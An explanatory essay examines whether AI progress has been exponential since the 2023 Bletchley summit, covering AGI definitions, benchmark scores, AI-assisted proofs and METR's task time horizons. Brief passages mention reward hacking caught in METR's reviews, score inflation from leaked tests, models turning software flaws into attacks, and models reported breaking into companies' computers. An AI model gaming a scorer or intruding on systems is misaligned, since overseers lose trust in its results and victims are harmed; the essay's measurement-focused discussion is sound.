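# Has AI progress been exponential since the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and when will AI match human cognition?

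## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

On 19 February 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an international summit in New Delhi that AI had been "on an exponential" for ten years and would surpass most people at most things within a few years. Such claims now affect government policy and very large investments. This one is hard to judge as stated because "exponential" and "most humans for most things" can each mean something modest or extraordinary.

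### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park, England. The British government convened the first summit there on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss the safety of the most capable AI systems. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, agreed a joint declaration on the opportunities and risks of AI. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, including Anthropic, agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release. Participants expected those models to arrive within a year and to be considerably more powerful.

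Amodei's claim about the years since then, and the years ahead, takes up a single sentence in the transcript in dig.watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026). It contains three assertions, and the evidence could support one of them while sinking another:

1. AI has been on an exponential for about ten years, as part of "a sort of Moore's law for intelligence".
2. AI is now "well advanced on that curve".
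3. Only "a small number of years" remain before AI models surpass "the cognitive capabilities of most humans for most things".

Amodei's claim covers the ten years before his speech, a period that began in early 2016, more than seven years before Bletchley. On his account, the trend did not change in November 2023, and the period since the summit is only its latest part. Data from that period could show that growth has stopped being exponential, but could not by themselves establish that it was exponential for a decade.

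"Well advanced" has meaning only in relation to some destination, because an exponential curve has no middle or end, and any stretch of it looks like any other once the axis is rescaled. The destination here is human ability, so the second assertion depends on the threshold in the third. Amodei also left the "small number of years" vague, naming neither a year nor a test that would show when AI had reached that threshold.

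Amodei also has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will soon outdo most humans, because Anthropic earns its money from AI models. In the same speech, Amodei announced a new office in Bengaluru and partnerships with Indian companies such as Infosys. Yet the same belief also leads Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, to call for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to block their release, rules that would bind Anthropic too. The commercial interest doesn't settle whether the claim is true, but it is a good reason to prefer measurements made by people outside the company.

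### Frontier models, benchmarks and saturation

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines frontier AI in nearly the same way, as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrow systems that could cause harm. Because the definition refers to "today's" models, the frontier moves as models improve, and a model that was at the frontier in 2023 may be far behind it now. Measuring progress therefore means measuring how far the frontier has moved.

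Researchers usually measure AI progress with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare models. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Leading benchmarks often reach saturation within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND.

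Saturation, when scores approach a test's maximum, makes it harder to judge the shape of AI progress. If a model raises the top score on a test from 50% to 100%, the score has doubled and can't double again, however much later models improve. Scores on any single benchmark must therefore flatten eventually, and this may reflect only the test's upper limit, not a slowdown in progress.

### Exponential growth and its rivals

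A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. In symbols,

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/T)

where H0 is the quantity at the start, t is the time elapsed and T is the *doubling time*, the time the quantity takes to double. What makes the growth exponential is that T stays constant. Taking logarithms gives log2 H(t) = log2 H0 + t/T, which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. This is why researchers plot such data on a logarithmic axis: exponential growth appears there as a straight line, and departures from it appear as bends.

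Exponential growth can be fast or slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". A savings account that pays 2% a year grows exponentially, but takes 35 years to double. Moore's law, as usually stated, says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year over six decades. At that rate it doubles about every 20 months and grows 58-fold in ten years. If it doubled every six months, it would grow about a millionfold in the same period. A claim that AI is on an exponential therefore means little without a doubling time, and Amodei did not give one.

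Three other growth patterns are alternatives to the exponential. One is linear growth, in which a quantity gains the same amount in each period, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

An *S-curve*, also called a logistic or sigmoid curve, looks exponential at first, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. In the standard logistic equation, a quantity at one tenth of its ceiling still grows at nine tenths of its initial percentage rate, and a little noise in the data can easily hide the difference. The bend becomes hard to miss only around the midpoint, where the percentage rate has fallen by half. Someone who has data from only the early part of the curve and does not know where the ceiling lies may be unable to tell it from an exponential.

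Growth is *superexponential* when the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on. Even infinitely many of these periods add up to only 24 months, so the quantity would become infinite within two years. Genewein and colleagues discuss this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, as a possible result of AI that speeds up AI research. They add that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow such growth long before it becomes infinite and turn it into an S-curve. Milder superexponential growth need not become infinite at any date.

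The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a different reason to expect superexponential growth, at least in one popular measure, the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It argues that if AI will one day outperform people at tasks of any length, the trend must at some point grow faster than any exponential, because an exponential gives a finite length at every date.

This leaves H undefined. Amodei spoke of "intelligence", which has no agreed unit. The inputs to AI are easier to count. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown exponentially for a decade, by about fourfold a year, doubling every six months. But ability need not grow at the same rate as computing. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, a tenfold yearly rise in computing produces one step a year, and ability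 grows in a straight line. If ability instead rises in proportion to computing, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues think either outcome is possible, "or anything in-between".

Amodei writes in the essay on policy that AI's "scaling laws" predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities as computing power grows, and that more than a decade of evidence supports them. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's performance to the resources spent on training it. Amodei was one of the researchers who published the best-known version in 2020. That version, however, concerns how accurately a model predicts text, which is different from general cognitive ability. Exponential growth in training resources therefore doesn't establish exponential growth in general cognitive ability, which has to be measured separately.

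### Five meanings of "human-level"

The other half of the claim needs a finishing line. Many people call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, but they define the term in so many ways that the AI Futures Project has largely given it up in favour of narrower milestones. Five definitions cover most of the range. From weakest to strongest they are:

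1. *Better than most people at most cognitive tasks.* This is Amodei's threshold. Genewein and colleagues set theirs close by: for them, AGI performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.
2. *Able to replace a company's programmers.* The AI Futures Project calls such a system an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, frame the test as a choice: the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.
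3. *Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).* A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it.
4. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).* The system beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
5. *Able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.* Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers when this would become feasible.

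Amodei's threshold is lower than the rhetoric around it suggests. Most people cannot draft a contract, read a scan or write a computer program, so a model could surpass most humans at each of these and still be worse than anyone who does it for a living. In New Delhi, Amodei spoke of "a country of geniuses in a data center", but he described the agents in it as more capable than "most humans at most things", which is a lower standard than "geniuses" implies. This description goes further than his first definition by adding that the agents coordinate at superhuman speed.

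The milestones for programmers and researchers compare AI working alone with people working without any AI. A company could have an Automated Coder and still employ programmers if the two together did better than either alone. The AI Futures Project also requires the Automated Coder to match the human coding staff while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. A SAR must meet that test and, with no more than another 1% of the computing power, match the "research taste" of the company's top researcher, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

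The group counts a system as TED-AI if, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely. This definition excludes in-person jobs such as plumbing and nursing.

They do count under the stronger definitions on the list. Grace and colleagues asked their question in two forms. "High-level machine intelligence" requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" requires the same for every occupation. In both forms, they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to exclude work where being human matters in itself, such as jury service.

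The order is only rough, because AI is uneven. A system might replace a company's programmers while still trailing most people at other ordinary mental tasks. Sarma and colleagues cite one attempt to measure this unevenness, in which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models against a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, reached 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, reached 57%, with a severe weakness in long-term memory. Names can also mislead. "High-level machine intelligence" has an older definition, under which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical human, and Sarma and colleagues use both definitions in the same review.

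### Why one forecaster can give dates many years apart

A forecaster might expect AI to master a hundred kinds of work, one after another. AI would master "most" of them when it reached the fifty-first, but "every" one only when it reached the hundredth, which may be far harder than the rest and may need a body. When Grace and colleagues asked about 39 specific tasks, installing the electrical wiring in a new home was among the few that respondents expected to take longer than a decade. Requiring AI to do all work "more cheaply" than people makes the date later still, since a machine that does a job superbly at ten times the wage would not qualify. The same person can therefore consistently give an early date for Amodei's threshold and a very late one for the automation of all work.

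The gap between the dates also depends on the growth curve the forecaster expects. The later milestones may follow the earlier ones within months if AI that automates research makes progress superexponential, but the gap could be long if research hits diminishing returns or runs short of computing power. The AI Futures Project's simulations include both outcomes.

Some of the spread in forecasts is harder to justify. Grace and colleagues asked two nearly identical questions, one about automating every task and one about automating every occupation, and occupations are made up of tasks. Yet in all three rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for occupations was more than sixty years later than the one for tasks. In the 2023 round, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations, so the gap between the combined forecasts does not show that any one person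 held both views. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. The occupation question came after several about particular jobs, which may have made respondents more cautious, and only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, despite the instruction to disregard adoption. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment.

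This mistake is easy to make because forecasters predict both. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people use it widely, and when it visibly changes the economy. In American manufacturing, productivity gains trailed the first use of electricity by two to four decades. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the lag for AI may be much shorter. Even so, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI soon and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until long afterwards may both be right. Amodei's sentence is about what models can do, so how quickly employers adopt them would neither confirm nor refute it.

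## What could AI do in November 2023, and what can it do now?

When governments met at Bletchley Park, the most capable public model was GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched in March 2023. GPT-4 and rivals such as Anthropic's Claude 2 could write fluent essays and short programs and answer exam questions in many subjects, but they did badly at problems that took many steps. According to OpenAI's report, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American mathematics contest for pupils up to about 16, in which a blank paper scored 37.5. It scored 60 on the contest for older pupils, near the middle of the field. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous then unsolved problem in mathematics.

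### Scores, domain by domain

Most of the latest scores below come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new flagship model. The later FrontierMath figures come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and the latest SWE-bench score comes from AgentWiki's *benchmark leaderboard* (2026). Only SWE-bench and GPQA date from the weeks around the summit. The other tests are newer, so their first scores come from models stronger than GPT-4.

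| Test | Early score | Between | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | under 2%, November 2024 | 40%, end of 2025 | 94%, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | 13%, October 2025 | 88%, June 2026 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 2%, October 2023 | 49%, October 2024 | 80.9%, March 2026 |
| GPQA (science) | 39%, November 2023 | 77%, September 2024 | 96.0%, September 2026 |
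| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 3%, May 2025 | 24%, late 2025 (contest winner) | 95.0%, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games, standard setup) | under 1%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 70.3%, November 2026 |

**Mathematics.** FrontierMath is a set of several hundred problems, nearly all unpublished, that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Every model scored below 2% when the test appeared, according to Digital Applied (2026).

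Part of the rise since then, from 40% to 94%, comes from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that the organisation corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026 because they contained errors, which raised scores across the board. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, has privileged access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in use in 2025, with solutions. OpenAI's score of 97.6% on that tier represents 40 of the 41 problems that remain unpublished. But Anthropic has no such access, and Claude Fable 5.1 solves 36 of the 41 in OpenAI's own table. Privileged access can therefore explain little of the change since October 2025, when the best model solved six of 48.

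**Programming.** In SWE-bench, a model receives the code of a real Python project and a report of a bug or missing feature, and must write a change that makes the project's tests pass. Jimenez and colleagues published the benchmark in October 2023 with 2,294 such reports. Human programmers had already resolved all of them, though no one person had attempted the whole set. The best model, Claude 2, solved about 2%. Later scores usually refer to an easier set of 500 tasks that programmers screened for fairness in 2024, so comparing them with the 2023 score makes the rise look somewhat larger than it was.

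OpenAI left SWE-bench out of its results for GPT-6 Astra and reported scores on newer coding tests, where models have more room to improve. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, compared with 37.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

**Science.** GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. Rein and colleagues published it in November 2023 and found that specialists in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields, with web access and more than half an hour per question, got 34%, and GPT-4 got 39%. The later scores in the table are for the "Diamond" subset, 198 of the most thoroughly checked questions. In 2024, OpenAI gave these to people with doctorates, who scored about 70%. Its model o1 scored higher.

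**Abstract reasoning.** François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that a model cannot have seen before. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. On the first version, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored only about 5% in 2024; GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98.5%. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, includes only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. In the ARC-AGI organisers' contest for programs that work offline, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

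ARC-AGI-3 drops the solver into a simple game without explaining the rules or the goal. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its reasoning from one step to the next. With the second setup, the model finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The higher score is the better guide to what the system can do, since the settings are general and any customer can switch them on. The standard setup is fairer for comparison with the models that scored under 1% in March. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the extra software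 and 70.3% without it.

**Medicine.** The before-and-after comparison is weakest in medicine, because GPT-4 already did well on the available tests. In March 2023, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft found that it scored more than 20 points above the pass mark on practice material for the United States medical licensing exam. Researchers have since turned to open-ended questions and grade the answers against doctors' criteria. On OpenAI's HealthBench, from May 2025, GPT-4o scored 32% and the newer o3 scored 60%. On a different test, HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5%. OpenAI lists no doctors' score alongside these results, so they don't show how close the models are to a competent physician.

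### Open problems

Somebody already knew the answer to every question in those tests, except perhaps the faulty ones. During 2026, models began to solve large numbers of open problems. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which is that in any network without a bridge (a link whose removal would split it), some collection of closed loops passes along every link exactly twice. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, but that formal validation could take several years. Todd also counts hundreds of other important problems that AI had solved by October.

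OpenAI announced a proof, produced with help from GPT-6 Astra, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that this was true for 246, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240. The model also improved a term that had stood for over 80 years in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests how often models succeed when somebody else picks the problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. A model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and no internet access. By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68, many through a single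 OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. The other 51 conjectures were still open, so most problems of this standard remained out of reach.

Three weeks later, on 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line in the complex plane. This puts a tight limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

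Volunteers checked it within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they did:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. This matters because a flawless proof of a subtly different statement would be worthless.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
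- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several separately written programs checked the proof itself. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, given the usual axioms of set theory.

These checks cannot establish how much of the work was Claude's. According to Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards the full problem, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted five days after the proof's release that nobody could yet explain it completely in ordinary mathematical prose. The result is stronger evidence of what an expert and a model can do together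 than of what the model would have done alone.

AI has become part of ordinary mathematical work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Are the companies overstating it?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, think AI companies have exaggerated their recent results. *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (Gebru and Bender, 2026) reviews several months of announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI, some about mathematics and some about models that broke into other companies' computers. Gebru and Bender argue that specialists who examined these episodes found much less than the companies had advertised. They attribute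 the break-ins to poor security and say the mathematics was less new than it had seemed. They also object to the language of "superintelligence" and runaway models, which they say makes a product sound powerful while shifting responsibility for its behaviour away from the company that built it.

The essay appeared in September, before OpenAI released 700 proofs and two months before the Riemann proof. Its account is hard to reconcile with those results. A proof checker's output doesn't depend on who paid for the proof, and members of the Lean community ran the checks on Alpöge's code. As for novelty, the Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for 167 years. The proof may recombine older ideas, as much of human mathematics does.

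Their complaint is stronger on questions that a checker can't settle. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that Alpöge works at Anthropic, so the only account of how much Claude contributed comes from an employee of the company that sells it. Companies also announce successes and rarely list the problems their models failed to solve. And even a deep proof doesn't show that a model can do most of what people do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, took roughly this position in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He thought the system was impressive, but that it was probably at its best where answers are easy to verify and wasn't proof of general intelligence.

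### Rapid but uneven

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a regular scientific assessment of AI progress to have a source independent of the AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February and concluded that capabilities had kept improving quickly, especially in mathematics, programming and autonomous work. It cited gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. It also cited progress in coding agents. A year earlier they had been reliable only on jobs that a programmer could do in less than ten minutes, and now they could handle some 30-minute jobs.

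The authors called this progress "jagged". The same systems that answered expert science questions could fail to count the objects in a picture, reason poorly about physical space, or get stuck after a basic error in a long task. They thought it plausible that progress would slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically in the years to 2030, and did not predict which would happen.

The evidence in the report stops before December 2025, so it predates everything in the previous sections about open problems. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explains that updates had begun to appear between editions to deal with this problem. AI's abilities are still uneven, though the report's examples are out of date. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, measures how often a model without the right answer gives a wrong one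 instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The rate was 51% for GPT-6 Astra, a large improvement on 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But this means that a model that can help prove new theorems about primes still gives a wrong answer about half the time when it doesn't know a fact.

### Why the scores do not reveal the shape of progress

MMLU, the standard test of general knowledge in 2023, shows little of AI's progress since the summit because scores were already near their ceiling. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score cannot go much above 93%. GPQA now has a similar problem. In OpenAI's table, six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0% on the Diamond subset, a spread of about seven questions.

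Researchers respond by writing harder tests, which creates the opposite illusion. They pick questions that current models get wrong, so scores on each new test start near zero and can only rise. Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU, began in early 2025 with a best score of 13.4%; by September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0% using tools. A table made mostly of recent tests, like the one above, will show steep climbs whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. Putting many tests on a common scale helps, but it requires assumptions of its own.

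Leakage can also inflate scores. Models learn from internet text, and if that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model may partly remember solutions it appears to work out. SWE-bench is exposed to this because the human fixes are public. Results on ExploitBench, where a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, suggest how large the effect might be. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that Astra had seen some of the flaws before, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Open problems avoid leakage because there is no existing proof for a model to remember.

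Even with an uncontaminated test, the apparent pace depends on the measure used. If we treat FrontierMath's launch score as 2%, models gained 38 percentage points in the first thirteen months and 54 in the next nine, so the monthly gain roughly doubled. But equal gains in percentage points don't reflect equal gains in ability, since it is usually easier to go from 45% to 50% than from 94% to 99%. A common remedy is to use the odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The odds grew about 31% a month at first and 42% a month afterwards, which is a much milder acceleration.

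Epoch AI's first review, in May 2026, flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If models could earn nothing on those, the highest possible score before the correction was about 67%, and a score of 40% meant solving 60% of the sound problems. Adjusting the scores on that assumption alone turns the acceleration into a slight slowdown, with the odds growing about 35% a month up to the end of 2025 and 30% a month after it.

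## How fast has the length of tasks AI can finish grown?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can finish, because task length, unlike a test score, has no maximum. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best models, that length rose from about four minutes at the time of the Bletchley summit to about twelve hours in February 2026. In November 2026, METR estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The lengths are rough, and the latest could be several times too high or too low, but the growth rate has held up much better under criticism.

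### How METR measures a time horizon

METR calls this length a model's *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models. The tasks range from looking up a fact to writing a function or training a small AI model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that about four people typically attempt each task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR pays them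 $50 to $100 an hour, plus one bonus for succeeding and another for beating everyone else's time. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.

Models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, with software that lets them use tools. An automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or failure. METR's staff also review suspicious runs for "reward hacking", in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended.

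The third step is to fit a curve to each model's results. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, and METR assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly in between. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematics problems, gives the formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. METR finds the 80% horizon where the same curve crosses 80%.

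Suppose the logarithms are base 2 and β is 0.6, so each doubling of task length subtracts 0.6 from the number inside the brackets. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and 2^2.3 is about 5, so the 80% horizon is about one fifth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% chance of finishing a five-hour task would have an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 35% chance on a ten-hour one. On this curve, it would have a 99% chance only on tasks of about a minute and a half or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

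The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as how long a model can work on its own. Models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't imply even odds on every two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

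METR does not assume exponential growth in its method. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, it calculates the horizons without using release dates. METR uses the dates only afterwards, to plot the horizons against time.

### From four minutes to twelve hours

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

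In January 2026, METR published a larger version of the test, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. METR also corrected or dropped tasks that were confusing, had faulty scoring or were easy to cheat on. All the horizons below come from that release except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

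| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
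| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last model METR added to this version, in May 2026, was an early form of Claude Mythos Preview. When adding it, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

The horizon grew about 200-fold in the 27 months between GPT-4's November version and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every three and a half months. Even if GPT-4's true horizon was at the top of its uncertainty interval and Opus 4.6's was at the bottom, the horizon still grew 42-fold, doubling every five months.

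The starting date matters too. Measured horizons hardly moved for a year after GPT-4 came out, and Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, was still at about four minutes. Counting from GPT-4's launch in March 2023 instead of November adds eight months in which nothing happened, and stretches the doubling time from three and a half months to four and a half. METR reduces this problem by fitting a line through all the models that set a record, but its results still depend on where the line begins:

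| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure of 197 days relies on the original estimates for models released before 2023, which METR did not test again.

Both sets of tasks show growth speeding up, but by different amounts. The new tasks lowered the estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the growth trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones. The models had not changed, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth mostly because METR changed the tasks.

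In August 2025, before the new version came out, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. The blog post *METR Time Horizons*, a response to the January release, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, made up a sizeable part of the companies' spending on computing.

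METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is again tenfold growth a year. The update added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It found that models were weaker on tasks that called for judgment. The new doubling time is shorter than January's 131 days but lies within January's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, so the difference could be chance. More importantly, the fast trend persisted when METR extended the test to longer tasks.

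### Thirty-six months of doubling

METR's three headline rates imply very different growth over the 36 months from the Bletchley summit to November 2026. The table applies each rate to GPT-4's horizon of 3.6 minutes.

| Doubling time | Growth in 36 months | 3.6 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (March 2025 paper) | about 35-fold | 2 hours |
| 131 days (January 2026) | about 330-fold | 20 hours |
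| 3.6 months (November 2026) | about 1,000-fold | 61 hours |

Sixty-one hours is about a week and a half of full-time work, while two hours is a morning's work. Even the confidence interval around a single rate gives a wide range for growth since the summit, from about 110-fold at 161 days per doubling to about 1,200-fold at 107 days.

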